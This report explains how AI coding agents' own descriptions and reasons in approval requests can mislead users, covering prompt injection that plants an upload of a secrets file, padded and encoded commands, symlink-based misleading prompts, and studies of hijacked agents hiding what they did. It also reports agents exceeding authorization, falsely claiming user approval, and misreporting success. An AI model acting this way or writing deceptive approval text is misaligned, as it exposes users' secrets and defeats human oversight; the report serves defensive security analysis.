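# Agent-written explanations in approval requests and how they can mislead users

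## What an approval request contains and who writes each part

An AI agent is a language model that can act through tools, for example by running commands on a computer, editing files, fetching web pages or sending messages. Two well-known programming agents are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The model itself only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and gives its exact inputs, such as the shell tool and the command `npm test`. Software around the model, called the harness, carries out the call and returns the result to the model as text. This cycle repeats until the task is done.

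The harness sits between the tool call and its effect, so it can pause and ask a person for approval first. The message it shows is called an approval request. The action is what will execute if the person agrees. The explanation is any text the agent has written about the action, either in the request or in the chat just above it. Most approval requests contain both, and the same model usually writes both.

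### When the harness stops to ask

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Claude Code by default asks for approval before it runs commands or modifies files. It can read and search files without asking, and users can write rules that let particular commands run without approval. In auto mode, a second model reviews actions instead of the user. Anthropic says a few actions, including commands that delete certain critical directories, prompt the user in every mode.

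Codex has a different default. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* separates the sandbox, which enforces limits on the files and networks the agent can reach, from the approval policy, which determines when the agent must stop and ask. With the standard settings, Codex can read and edit files and run commands inside the project folder without asking, but it has no network access. It needs approval to edit files elsewhere or run a command that uses the network. For connected apps and MCP tools (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting outside tools to agents), Codex always asks when the tool's provider has labeled the tool destructive.

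A Claude Code user on default settings may get approval requests for ordinary commands all day, while a Codex user mostly gets them when the agent needs to act outside the sandbox. Both products would normally ask the user before uploading a file to an outside server.

### A settings file and a planted instruction

Agents read a lot of text that their users did not write, such as web pages, source code, support tickets and the output of other programs. The harness gives this text to the model alongside the user's request, and the model may follow an instruction in it as if the user had given it. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content the agent will read to steer it away from what the user asked. The attacker never has to talk to the agent or touch the user's computer; a sentence in the right file can be enough. Anthropic lists prompt injection among four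 reasons an agent might take a dangerous action, and OpenAI tells Codex users to treat web results as untrusted even when they come from OpenAI's own stored index. A compromised agent is one whose output is being steered by someone other than its user. The attack changes only the model's output, so the harness, its rules and its sandbox work as they did before.

In an example adapted slightly from Anthropic's post, a user asks an agent to fix a bug. While looking through the project, the agent reads a file containing a planted instruction to send the project's `.env` file to an outside web address "for validation". A `.env` file stores a program's settings, commonly including passwords and access keys. The agent writes a tool call to upload the `.env` file, and the harness pauses the call and shows an approval request.

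| Part of the request | In the example | Who writes it | Does it affect what runs? | Does the harness check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executable inputs | A command that uploads the settings file to an outside address | The model | Yes | Yes, against permission rules and the sandbox |
| One-line description | "Validate project configuration" | The model | No | No known check against the command |
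| Stated reason | "The fix needs a validated configuration" | The model | No | No known check against the command |
| Chat text above | "I found the bug. One configuration check and I'm done." | The model | No | No known check against the command |
| Fixed wording and choices | "Allow this action?" | The harness's developers | The person's answer does | It is the harness's own text |

The wording in the table is illustrative, and the table combines features of two products. Claude Code has the one-line description, and Codex has the stated reason.

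### The inputs that run

In Claude Code, a call to the shell tool has a `command` field, which holds the text the shell will execute, and optional settings such as a time limit. Anthropic documents these inputs in its reference for hooks, which are scripts that users or administrators set to run at certain points in the agent's work. The harness compares the call with the user's allow, ask and deny rules. For file tools, it also converts abbreviated and relative paths into absolute ones before any hook receives them, so an agent cannot evade a path check by writing the path differently.

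Hooks can also replace the inputs. A script may rewrite a command after the model proposes it and then have the harness show the user the rewritten version. Developers who build their own applications on Claude can also change the inputs. Anthropic's *Handle approvals and user input* explains that the harness pauses and passes the tool's name and inputs to a function in the application. The application collects the user's answer and returns either a refusal or an approval with the inputs attached. The tool then runs with the returned inputs, and Claude is not told if they have changed. Normally, the application returns them unchanged. The developer decides what the user sees, and nothing in this exchange requires the application to display the command next to its description, though Anthropic's sample code prints both.

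Codex sends its client program (the terminal or editor window the user sees) a similar bundle. According to OpenAI's *Codex App Server*, the pending command appears with its working directory, followed by an approval request. The client returns the user's decision, the server confirms that someone has answered the request, and a final message reports whether the command completed, failed or was declined. Requests for network access also include the destination host and protocol. OpenAI advises client developers to build a network-specific prompt for these requests, because the command may not be a meaningful preview of what the user is deciding. For the settings file, the network detail would show the user the outside address, which is the most alarming fact in the request, but not which file is being sent there.

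### The one-line description

In Claude Code, the description is part of the same tool call as the command. Anthropic's example pairs the command `rm -rf node_modules` with the description "Remove node_modules directory". The reference defines the field as "Optional description of what the command does", and this definition does not require the description to match the command.

The model writes the description and the command together, in one piece of output, and the shell uses only the command. According to Anthropic's reference, the harness runs its first hooks after Claude has created the tool's parameters, and the description is one of those parameters. This was not obvious to outsiders. The security company Checkmarx studied such descriptions in *Turning AI Safeguards Into Weapons with HITL Dialog Forging* (HITL stands for human in the loop) and admitted that it did not know how Claude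 or any other agent constructs them.

Checkmarx also found that an attacker can alter the description through indirect prompt injection, as one would expect if the model writes it. The company recommended that developers generate the description only after the rest of the dialog is complete and check that it accurately reflects the operation. These recommendations suggest that Claude Code was doing neither when Checkmarx reported the problem in August 2025. Anthropic's current documentation still lists the description among the inputs the model supplies.

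### The reason Codex asks its model to give

Codex has a field for why the agent wants to run a command, while Claude Code has one for what the command does. OpenAI's client documentation lists an optional `reason` among the contents of an approval request but doesn't specify who writes it. The code shows that the model does. A mirror of the open-source Codex repository contains the change that introduced the mechanism, *[approval_policy] Add OnRequest approval_policy (#1865)*. Its developers described the idea as telling the model about the sandbox and letting it "decide when it will need to break the sandbox". The change added two inputs to the shell tool, a yes-or-no flag with which the model asks to run a command outside the sandbox and a `justification` field for a "1-sentence explanation of why we want to run this command". The harness previously passed no reason when it built the approval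 request, and the change made it pass the model's sentence.

The function that decides whether a command needs approval takes the command, the approval policy, the sandbox policy, the list of commands the user has already approved, and the flag, but not the justification. If the model sets the flag, Codex asks the user, unless the command is already on a trusted list or the user has turned the sandbox off. If the model leaves the flag unset, the command runs inside the sandbox, where an upload to an outside address would fail under the default settings. The model therefore decides when to ask, and the sandbox limits what it can do without asking. The justification affects neither, and when a person decides on the request, only that person reads it.

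Later versions kept the arrangement but renamed the flag. The instructions in *refactoring with_escalated_permissions to use SandboxPermissions instead (#7750)* tell the model to fill in the justification when it reruns a blocked command, and to prefer the tool over ordinary prose when requesting approval. Cunningham, an OpenAI developer, calls the field "agent-authored" in *guardian initial feedback / tweaks (#13897)*. That change concerns an automatic reviewer, a separate model that allows or blocks actions in place of a person. Codex passes this reviewer the justification as part of the structured action, but some other reviewers never see the agent's explanation.

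Codex also lets users and administrators write rules about particular commands, and these rules have an optional field with the same name, `justification`. OpenAI describes it as the rationale for the rule's existence. The person who writes a rule fills in this field before any agent has proposed anything, so it is unrelated to the sentence the model writes when it requests approval.

### The chat text above the request

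Agents usually write messages while they work, such as "I found the cause; I just need to check the configuration." Such a message may appear directly above the approval request, but neither product treats it as part of the request. Codex sends the agent's messages and its proposed commands to the client as separate items of different types. In Claude's development kit, the function that handles approvals receives the tool's name and inputs, with no field for the preceding message.

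The separation can be much weaker on the screen. Checkmarx noted that Claude Code, which runs in a terminal, set its approval dialog apart with only a one-pixel border, while Microsoft's Copilot Chat, in a graphical editor, made the boundary easier to see. A user who has just read the agent's account of the bug reads the request as a continuation of it.

Administrators also have some influence over chat text. Anthropic lets a hook replace the agent's messages on screen, for example to remove secret keys, while the stored transcript keeps the original wording.

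### Fixed wording, choices and added notes

The harness's developers, or whoever built the application around it, write the question at the end ("Allow this action?") and the choices under it, so a compromised agent does not write these words in an ordinary approval request. They are the least informative words in the request because they are the same for a harmless command and a harmful one.

Some of the choices in an approval request cover more than the action shown. Codex lets the user accept a command once or for the whole session. Applications built on Claude can offer to save a rule that lets matching calls run without a prompt in later sessions. A user who chose that option for the settings file upload would also be agreeing to future uploads.

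Other people can add text to the request. When a hook in Claude Code triggers a confirmation prompt, the harness shows the user a reason written by the hook's author. A label shows whether the hook came from a settings file, a plugin or a skill (a packaged set of instructions for the agent).

Two other dialogs look similar, but the model writes all of their content. In one, Claude asks the user for a decision, such as which web framework to use, and offers possible answers. In the other, which appears in plan mode, Claude presents a plan for approval. Neither dialog shows a command that will run when the user clicks.

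### Why requests include an explanation at all

An approval request that shows only the command can be hard to read, because commands can be long, full of abbreviated options, and chained so that the output of one step feeds the next. In *Add “Explain” to shell command approval (Run once / Allow / Skip)*, a user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, asked its makers for an "Explain" button on command approvals. The explanation would cover what each option does, the order of the steps, the expected outcome, and how the command relates to the agent's current task. The user complained of "approving opaque one-liners" and said that the workaround was to ask the agent in the chat. This is one person's request, but the difficulty is familiar to anyone who has tried to read an unfamiliar shell command.

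The wish list contains two kinds of information. The first is what a command's options mean and the order in which its steps run. Software that can interpret the tool's commands can work this out without the agent's help. The second is the agent's intent, which can't be worked out from the command alone. For example, `rm -rf node_modules` deletes a folder of installed packages, but the command doesn't show whether the agent wants a clean reinstall or has misunderstood the task. Claude Code's description mostly explains the command, and Codex's justification mostly explains the intent.

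The agent is the natural source for a command's purpose because it chose the command. The reason it gives in an approval request is therefore useful when it is working for its user. In the settings-file case, the harness can determine that a file is about to leave the machine and where it is going, but the displayed purpose, validation, came from the planted file.

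## Three ways an explanation comes to be false

In the settings-file example, the user reads about a configuration check while the command sends a file of passwords to an outside address. An attacker can cause that mismatch by feeding the agent a false claim or by telling it what to write. An agent can also cause it without an attacker. The table shows the same upload under each of these three causes, again with illustrative wording.

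| Route | What happened before the request | What the user reads | What is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misled agent | Planted text presented the upload as the team's usual validation step | "Send settings to the team's validation service" | The address belongs to the attacker |
| Dictated wording | Planted text ordered the upload and supplied a harmless description for it | "Check configuration file for errors" | Nothing checks the file; the command sends it away |
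| Overeager agent | Nobody planted anything; the agent found a public checking website and decided to use it | "Run the online check you approved" | The user never approved an upload |

### The agent believes a planted claim

Here, a model believes a claim if it treats the claim as true in both what it writes and what it does. The misled agent accurately says that the command sends the settings off the machine, but it repeats the planted text's false claim about who receives them. The planted text need not be an instruction. If an agent is looking for the right way to test its fix, a false line in the project's documentation could be enough to mislead it.

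The model had some warning signs. It could usually tell that the claim came from a file, not the user, and it could see that the file held secrets and that the address was outside the project. But it could not see who ran the service at that address.

Some experimental evidence suggests that agents in this position do not register that they are doing anything wrong. Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *The Agent Knew*, trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of open-weight models to flag actions the agent was about to take without authorization. On AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection, the classifier did not flag agents that followed an injection signed in the user's name. The researchers' explanation is that the agents mistook the injection for a real request. The classifier's failure to flag them is fairly weak evidence of that belief. After the researchers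 recalibrated it on 29 AgentDojo tasks, it could separate agents following an injection from agents doing ordinary work, so the models' internal states did differ between the two cases.

A more honest model would still repeat the false claim. Honesty helps only if the model also says where the claim came from. A statement such as "A project file says this is the team's service, and I haven't confirmed it" at least gives the user something to check. A model that is better at ignoring instructions in the content it reads would stop many of these attacks, but it would still have to rely on project files for ordinary facts.

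Robustness helps even less when the false context comes through the user. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine setup work, but it also had the agent send cloud credentials to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 retries. Anthropic says a human contractor given that script would have done the same.

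An agent can also mislead its successor, a fresh copy that continues a long task from the agent's summary. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) examined what happens when such summaries contain unsupported statements about permission. In the clearest cases, an approval had later been withdrawn, but the summary left out the withdrawal. The successor went ahead in 10 of 12 runs on a task about closing an issue and in 8 of 12 on one about renaming a folder. When the researchers reworded the unsupported statements neutrally, it went ahead in 1 of 12 runs on each task. In one set of tests, the same kind of edit raised the number of runs in which the successor asked for confirmation from 2 of 60 to 27 of 60. The effect came entirely from summaries by one small open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b, so it may be weaker in larger models. Still, a successor misled this way would be sincere if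 it told its user that the action was already approved.

### An attacker dictates the wording

When the wording of an explanation is dictated to the model, the user may read "Check configuration file for errors" while the command uploads the file. The model could have noticed the problem without any outside information, because the description it wrote contradicts the command.

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, describe a public competition in which attackers had to make an agent do something harmful and leave it out of its final message to the user. In some scenarios, the agent also had to mislead the user about what it had done. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The assistant marks an email about a critical deadline as read and gives the user an ordinary-looking summary that omits it. The 464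 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These figures do not transfer directly to approval requests, because the judges scored the message the agent wrote after the harm, whereas an approval request comes before it. Seven of the 41 scenarios tested only whether the harmful action happened, so some of the successes are not evidence of concealment. The attackers could also see the whole conversation leading up to their attack and knew which tool call they had to trigger, and the researchers treat the results as an upper bound for this kind of single-turn attack. The competition still shows that one piece of planted text can control both what an agent does and what it tells its user.

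This route would fail if the model refused to write a false description no matter who asked. The attacker would then have to deceive the agent or accept a request that openly described an upload. But the model is already following an instruction it should have ignored, and it would have to stay honest despite that same instruction.

Robustness to attacks addresses the cause, and it has improved a lot. Anthropic reports that in a benchmark from Gray Swan, the security company that also hosted the competition, a single attack attempt on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeds about 0.1% of the time. After 100 attempts that adapt to the model's responses, the success rate rises to 5–6%. An attacker who can plant text in many files or web pages gets more than one attempt, and Anthropic says that protection inside the model will never be completely effective.

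### An overeager agent justifies going too far

Even without planted text, an agent can upload the settings file to a website that checks configuration files. It does this to confirm its fix, and treats the user's request to fix the bug as permission. Anthropic's internal log of agent misbehavior includes a very similar case, in which an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub access token to an internal computing cluster. Anthropic attributes this to overeagerness, meaning that the agent took initiative in a way the user didn't intend.

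Anthropic gives two examples of what an agent could write to justify such an action, "this is safe because the user implicitly approved it earlier" and "this target is definitely agent-owned". Both are illustrations, not quotations from the log, but they would fit situations in it. In one, a user asked an agent to cancel "my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else.

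*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) found that agents exceeded their authorization in 19.2% of 6,864 test runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% depending on the model and harness. The study did not count the justifications agents gave for these actions.

Fayyazi and colleagues examined 894 changes to customer records made by four commercial models on τ²-bench, a simulated customer-service test. In 26% of the 227 changes that broke policy, the agent first told the customer something false that made the change look permitted, such as that a ticket had been "booked within 24 hours". The researchers estimated the true share at about 40% after correcting for false statements that their method missed. The agents made no such statement before any of the 667 permitted changes. The models date from early 2025 and are old by now.

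Real coding sessions contain similar claims. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* studied 8,600 sessions and found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2% of them and severe evasion of monitoring in around another 2%. Some agents falsely claimed approval from review agents.

Sometimes the model has to guess what the user has authorized. Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave Claude Code harmless tasks with and without a statement of what the user had authorized. The rate of overeager actions was 17.1% without the statement and zero with it. An agent that writes "you approved this" without having such a statement may have guessed wrong.

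*Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) describes a case in which the guess was harder to excuse. A researcher forwarded an article about a software tool to the lab's agent for discussion and later wrote "continué", meaning the agent should keep talking. The agent replied "with your approval, I will proceed to install" and began installing in the same turn, without waiting for an answer. It added 107 components and overwrote a registry. Six hours earlier, another agent had passed on the researcher's decision not to install the tool, and the first agent had acknowledged it. Afterwards the agent blamed its reading of "continue". That may be true, but a model's account of its own mistake is not strong evidence.

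Fayyazi and colleagues also built simulated tasks in which one fact, such as a line of policy, ruled an action out. Some agents read that fact, took the action anyway, and then asked for permission. Of the 61 such requests the researchers checked, 51 were worded as though the action were still pending. A user who refuses one of these believes they have prevented an action that has already happened. This risk arises when the agent itself asks for permission, in the chat or through a messaging tool. The harness's own approval requests avoid it because they come before the action.

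In its system card for Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic similarly reports that the model sometimes still takes reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals. Analyses of the model's internal state indicate that it is aware, while taking these actions, that they are transgressive. The same model had the best result so far on a Gray Swan prompt-injection benchmark. Its resistance to injection did not prevent the overeager actions, and there is no reason it should, since they don't result from an injection.

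Honesty would help more here than in the other two cases. An honest request for the upload would read something like "You didn't ask me to send this file anywhere, but an online checker could confirm the fix." The upload would still be a bad idea, but the user would know enough to refuse it. An agent that has honestly misread its instructions also needs better judgment about what the user meant.

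### Other ways to misrepresent an action

Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, lists four ways an attacker who controls an agent can make an approval misrepresent an action. One is a false summary, where the agent describes a harmful command as something benign. This is the only one of the four that depends on the user believing the explanation. The others would work on a user who ignored everything the agent wrote:

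- **Padding:** harmless text fills the request until the dangerous part of the command scrolls out of view.
- **Encoding:** the command appears in full, but in a scrambled form that a person can't read.
- **Swapping:** the user approves one action and a different one runs.

An attacker can combine them. In Weng's worked example, the description is "Apply the recommended editor settings", but the encoded command downloads and runs code from the internet. The encoding keeps the user from noticing that the description is false.

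All four items concern what the action is, so the list doesn't cover false reasons. An approval request can show the right command and describe it accurately but still mislead the user about why the agent wants to run it.

### Why a false reason is harder to catch

A user can check a description such as "Check configuration file for errors" against the command, because the request contains everything needed for the comparison. The user may lack the skill or patience to do this, and encoding the command can stop even a user who has both.

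The reason an agent gives for a command depends on facts that the command doesn't show. The misled agent's claim that the team validates its settings with an outside service is fully consistent with the upload command. To find out that it is false, the user would have to ask a colleague or look up who owns the address. The claim that "the fix needs a validated configuration" is even harder to check, because the user would have to understand the bug they handed to the agent.

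Some reasons an agent gives concern what the user said, and the user is best placed to check those. But the user has to remember what they agreed to, perhaps hours earlier, and whether they later took it back. They may also have little motive to object. The customers on τ²-bench heard false justifications for changes to their own bookings, and in many cases they presumably wanted those changes.

Another model reviewing the action has the same difficulty. Anthropic's automatic reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the tool results. If an agent tries to delete "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the reviewer has no way to check whether the agent found the name through a query or invented it. Anthropic accepts this limitation because tool results can contain planted instructions.

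A user who doubts a reason can ask the agent about it in the chat, but a misled agent will sincerely repeat it.

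## Demonstrated cases and how strong they are

Most public demonstrations come from security companies, which test a popular coding agent, record what appears on the screen and report the result to the vendor. The best known is Checkmarx's *Bypassing AI Agent Defenses With Lies-In-The-Loop*, which named this kind of attack in September 2025.

### A harmful command above a reassuring report

The researchers tested Claude Code in a terminal on Windows and used the Windows calculator as a stand-in for malware. If an outsider's text could lead a user to approve opening the calculator, it could also lead them to approve any other command they had permission to run.

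In Checkmarx's earliest test, the agent proposed a routine check of the project's files, and the same command also opened the calculator. Claude Code displayed the command and the user approved it. Checkmarx reported this to Anthropic on 27 August 2025. An automated Anthropic account closed the report because the user had seen an explicit request and could have refused.

The researchers then made the command harder to see. They put their instructions in a GitHub issue, a bug report that anyone can file on a public project, and asked Claude Code to deal with the issue using a custom command that Anthropic recommends. The agent attached a long block of harmless-looking text to its command. The user saw the end of that text and the question of whether to proceed. The part that opened the calculator was above the top of the window, where the user could find it by scrolling up or making the window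 taller.

In a more polished version, the attached text looked like a security report. It described a critical flaw in the user's own code, gave the file and line, and proposed a fix, so approving the request looked like approving that fix. In the last variation, the researchers had the agent install a package whose setup script would have given an outsider control of the machine. The install ran, but the script failed because the test computer lacked a program it needed.

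This case involves padding at least as much as a false explanation, because the reassuring report was part of the command itself, in the field that the shell executes, and the harness displayed that field faithfully. The one-line description is no safer, because planted text can alter it too. The evidence for this is a screenshot in Checkmarx's December 2025 follow-up, which gives no count of how many attempts it took. Checkmarx added that an attacker can put harmless text both before and after the command, so a user who scrolls all the way up finds only more reassurance.

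The follow-up also examined Microsoft's Copilot Chat, which formats its text with Markdown, a simple notation that software turns into headings, boxes and the like. Checkmarx found that Copilot Chat did not clean out Markdown from other sources, so an attacker might be able to draw a convincing fake request. In the test, though, the request displayed the real command correctly, and the injected formatting took effect only after the user had answered, too late to influence the decision. The researchers had also typed the test text into the chat instead of planting it in a file or web page. They acknowledged that this case added no risk, and only guessed that some other agent would apply the formatting too early. The test therefore showed a display bug that could become dangerous, but it deceived nobody.

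### Why the vendors rejected the reports

Checkmarx sent Anthropic its report on forged approval requests on 28 August 2025, a day after the first report. Anthropic classified both as "Informative" and outside its threat model, the set of attacks it expects the product to withstand. According to Checkmarx, an Anthropic staff member wrote that the attack still required the user to select "Yes", and that users are responsible for reading the whole request, scrolling up if necessary. A way to run the command without the user's consent would have counted as a bug.

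Microsoft received Checkmarx's report on 15 October 2025 and acknowledged it the same day. On 28 October it said that engineers were still working on the issue, and on 4 November it closed the report without a fix. Its security team told Checkmarx that the behavior needed multiple actions that users don't take by default, that it did not reproduce reliably across environments, and that the product already displayed warnings. Microsoft also assumes that users review and trust the code they choose to run. It did pass the finding to the engineering team as a possible improvement in transparency.

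The vendors have a good case. An approval request exists so that a person can decide, and in these tests the person could see the real command in the same window. If every approval won by deception counted as a product flaw, there would be no clear line between a security bug and a bad decision, and attackers will always find new ways to make a harmful command look routine. Anthropic's rule is at least easy to apply, because it depends only on whether the code ran without consent. Checkmarx thanked the company for a prompt and reasonable response and called its explanations consistent and clear.

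The argument for taking Checkmarx's attack seriously is that human approval should protect users even when an agent is compromised, but here it depended on text the compromised agent had written. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, recommends human approval as a defense against prompt injection, and Google describes it as a final safeguard for when an injection has succeeded. Checkmarx compares the attack to phishing, except that most users have heard of phishing, while few know that their own assistant can be turned against them.

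Anthropic's rule is sensible for sorting bug reports, but it doesn't show that approval requests protect anyone. A request that regularly gets past a hurried developer is a poor safeguard, regardless of who is at fault. The advice to scroll up also assumes that the request contains accurate information somewhere, but in another set of tests it didn't.

### When the harness names the wrong file

In *GhostApproval* (8 July 2026), the security company Wiz described a weakness in six coding tools that involves symbolic links, or symlinks. A symlink is a file that points to another file, so anything written to the symlink ends up in that other file. Wiz prepared a project in which a file with the harmless name `project_settings.json` was a symlink to a sensitive file elsewhere on the computer, such as the list of keys that can log in remotely or a startup file that the shell runs whenever the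 user opens a terminal. When a user asked the agent to set up the project, the agent edited `project_settings.json` and so changed the sensitive file.

| Tool | What the user saw | When the sensitive file changed | Vendor's answer by July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | A request to edit `project_settings.json` | After approval | Outside the threat model; current versions warn about links |
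| Cursor | The proposed edit, under the harmless file name | After approval | Fixed in version 3.0 |
| Google Antigravity | A permission request with the link's path | After approval | Fixed in May |
| Amazon Q Developer | An "Undo" button | Before the user could respond | Fixed in May |
| Windsurf | "Accept" and "Reject" buttons | Before the user could respond | Report acknowledged, no fix yet |
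| Augment | Nothing to approve | Without asking | Report acknowledged, no fix yet |

Only three of the six reported cases involve a misleading approval request. Claude Code, Cursor and Antigravity asked the user first, then wrote to a file other than the one in the request. The other three tools wrote to disk without waiting for approval, which is arguably worse.

In these cases, the file name in the approval request was misleading, but the agent had not lied. The harness took the name from the path in the tool call without checking where that path led. According to Wiz, the model in Claude Code identified the link and its target in its reasoning, while the approval request asked only "Make this edit to project_settings.json?" Amazon Q's agent also recognized the link in its reasoning, and Augment's agent mentioned the real target in the chat. Expanding a shortened path into a full one, as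 Claude Code does before it runs hooks, would not help, because the full path would still show the link's location instead of its target.

In the Checkmarx tests, a careful user could ignore the agent's text, scroll up and find the real command. In Claude Code, by contrast, the true information was in the agent's text, and a user who ignored it and checked only the file name in the request would have approved the harmful edit.

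Anthropic rejected the report the day after Wiz submitted it in February 2026, saying that the user had confirmed at the start of the session that they trusted the folder and had then approved the edit. The researchers replied that consent requires accurate information, though they also said they had no definitive answer on how far a tool should protect someone who opens a malicious project. The researchers have the stronger argument, because the request contained nothing more for the user to read, whereas in the Checkmarx case Anthropic could say that the user should have read more.

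Parts of Wiz's account are unclear. It quotes both Claude Code and Augment as noting, in the same sentence, that the file was "actually a zsh configuration file" (zsh is a common command shell). It also quotes a different sentence from Claude Code about a link to Claude Code's own settings file. The quotations may come from separate tests, or one may be misplaced. The dates are also hard to reconcile. Anthropic told Wiz that it had added a warning about links in version 2.1.32, nine days before it received the report, as part of its own security work. But Wiz lists the later version 2.1.42 as affected. Perhaps the warning did not cover the case Wiz tested, though neither company explains the discrepancy.

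The main finding does not depend on these details. Google, Amazon and Cursor all treated the behavior as a vulnerability and fixed it. According to The Hacker News, another security company, Adversa AI, had reported the same pattern in May 2026 after testing six coding agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub Copilot. The finding is much better corroborated than the Checkmarx result, which relies on one company's tests of Claude Code.

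### How many people were really fooled

Checkmarx says that the attack worked on every developer who tested it, all of whom had agreed to take part. It doesn't say how many developers there were, who they were or what the researchers had told them. If the attack worked on five out of five, the true success rate could still be as low as about 55% (a one-sided 95% bound), and lower still if there were fewer than five. With twenty out of twenty, the bound rises to about 86%.

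The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. Measuring the effect of the reassuring text would have required showing other developers the same command without it. If most of them had also clicked yes, then habit or haste would explain the result and the text would have added little. The tests also combined the text with pushing the command out of view, so the two effects can't be separated.

A real attack has to work first on the agent and then on the person. Checkmarx warns that agents vary from run to run and that the results don't always reproduce, but it gives no success rate for the agent either. The tests are over a year old, and agents have become more robust since then, so that rate is probably lower today. Both companies sell security products, which gives them a commercial reason to make such attacks sound serious.

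Even so, the evidence shows that it was possible for text from a stranger to reach the approval request and change what the user read there. Anthropic did not dispute this, but it disagreed about who is responsible.

Current agents still have related weaknesses. In *From Approval to Abuse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), planted project files led Codex and Claude Code to request overly broad permissions with a plausible justification in 58 of 100 test cases. The paper assumed that users would approve these requests and did not test whether they would.

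*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that falsify the facts an agent relies on instead of changing its instructions. When an agent reads a comment, for example, it also sees a record of who wrote it. The researchers wrote text that the model mistook for such a record, so a stranger's comment appeared to come from a project maintainer. In another attack, an agent mistook planted text for the result of one of its own tools, so it accepted a proposed code change without reviewing the code. The attacks affected Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI.

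An agent in that position would presumably tell its user that the change had passed review, because it had itself been misled. Some defenses that stop planted instructions do little against planted facts. Against the strongest agent defenses, Choi and colleagues measured success rates of at most 0.7% for ordinary injected instructions and up to 50% for their own attacks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google acknowledged the reports, but that does not mean they agreed on a fix.

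### How often hijacked agents hide what they did

None of these demonstrations measured how often a compromised agent fails to tell its user about the compromise. Two larger studies did, but they examined the agent's final reply, not the approval request.

The competition run by Dziemian and colleagues judged the agent's action and its reply separately, using software to check the action and a model to score the reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those also passed the reply judge, for an overall success rate of 8.5%. Among attempts where Anthropic's models took the harmful action, the share that also passed the reply judge was 42% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 37% for Sonnet 4.5 and 24% for Opus 4.5.

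Opus 4.5, the strongest Claude model, was both harder to hijack and less likely to conceal a hijacking. When an attacker did get it to act, its reply failed the judge's criteria about three times in four, so an attentive user would probably have had some clue. The pattern does not hold for every model family. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite resisted attacks better than Nova 1 Premier, but when an attack succeeded, its replies passed both judges more often (38% against 33%).

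These shares are probably too high, because participants could read the agent's reply before deciding whether to submit an attempt for judging and had an incentive to submit the clean ones. Coding scenarios, the closest match to the tools discussed here, also had the lowest overall success rate, 2.5%, compared with 4.8% for agents with other kinds of tools.

Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Will the User Ever Know?*, split successful injections into hidden ones, where the agent's final reply gives no sign of the attacker's task, and disclosed ones, where the user could notice it. They ran 949 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's task from the AgentDojo benchmark on four models. GPT-4o labeled the replies, and humans checked a portion of them. The table gives the results for an attack they designed to stay hidden, with no defenses in place. The last column is the middle column divided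 by the first.

| Model | Did the attacker's task | Did it and left it out of the reply | Share of hijackings that stayed hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 55.4% | 36.0% | 65% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.5% | 23.8% | 73% |
| GPT-4o mini | 38.5% | 17.9% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.8% | 38.5% | 80% |

As the researchers emphasize, their attack produced more hidden hijackings than any earlier one. But the strongest older attack had hidden shares of 79%, 54%, 50% and 83% on the same four models, so the new attack was better at staying hidden only on Llama. On the other three, it mostly succeeded more often, which also raised the number of hidden cases.

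The wording of an attack can still greatly affect whether the user finds out, even when it barely changes how often the agent is hijacked. On Llama, another older attack hijacked the agent about as often as the new one (32.1% against 32.5%), but the agent left the attacker's task out of its reply in only 2.6% of runs, compared with 23.8% for the new attack.

In the study, a defense that compares each tool call with the user's task cut the new attack's success on Qwen from 55.4% to 11.2%. Of the remaining hijackings, 96% were hidden (10.75 of 11.17 percentage points). On each of the other three models, the hidden share was higher with the defense than without it, at between 74% and 89%. The defense helps a lot, because hidden hijackings became rarer overall, but when an attack got past it, the final reply was even less likely to alert anyone.

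All four models are old by the standards of late 2026. Lee and colleagues also count silence as concealment, which includes cases where an agent asked to summarize someone's spending does so correctly but doesn't mention that it also changed their password, even if everything in its reply is true.

That makes it hard to apply these rates to approval requests. An agent can hide a finished action by not mentioning it, but the harness normally displays at least part of a pending action whether the agent mentions it or not. To get the user's approval, the agent has to describe the action wrongly, or vaguely enough that the user doesn't look closer. Some agents that stay silent about a finished action might not do that. The user in these benchmarks also never sees a command to compare with the agent's words, though in practice users may not read the command they are shown. Neither study scored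 the descriptions and reasons that hijacked agents write in the request itself, which would be a direct measurement.

### Attacks outside research

There seems to be no public record of an attack in which a real victim approved a harmful action because of a forged or misleading approval request. The cases above are tests by researchers. The Hacker News reported in July 2026 that there was no sign of anyone using GhostApproval in a real attack.

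The closest real incident it mentions is the Miasma worm of June 2026, which planted configuration files for AI agents in a Microsoft Azure code repository. The worm's code ran as soon as a developer opened the project in Claude Code, Cursor or Gemini. GitHub disabled 73 affected Microsoft repositories in response. As described, the attack did not need to deceive anyone at an approval request. Attackers may not bother to forge these requests while they can avoid them.

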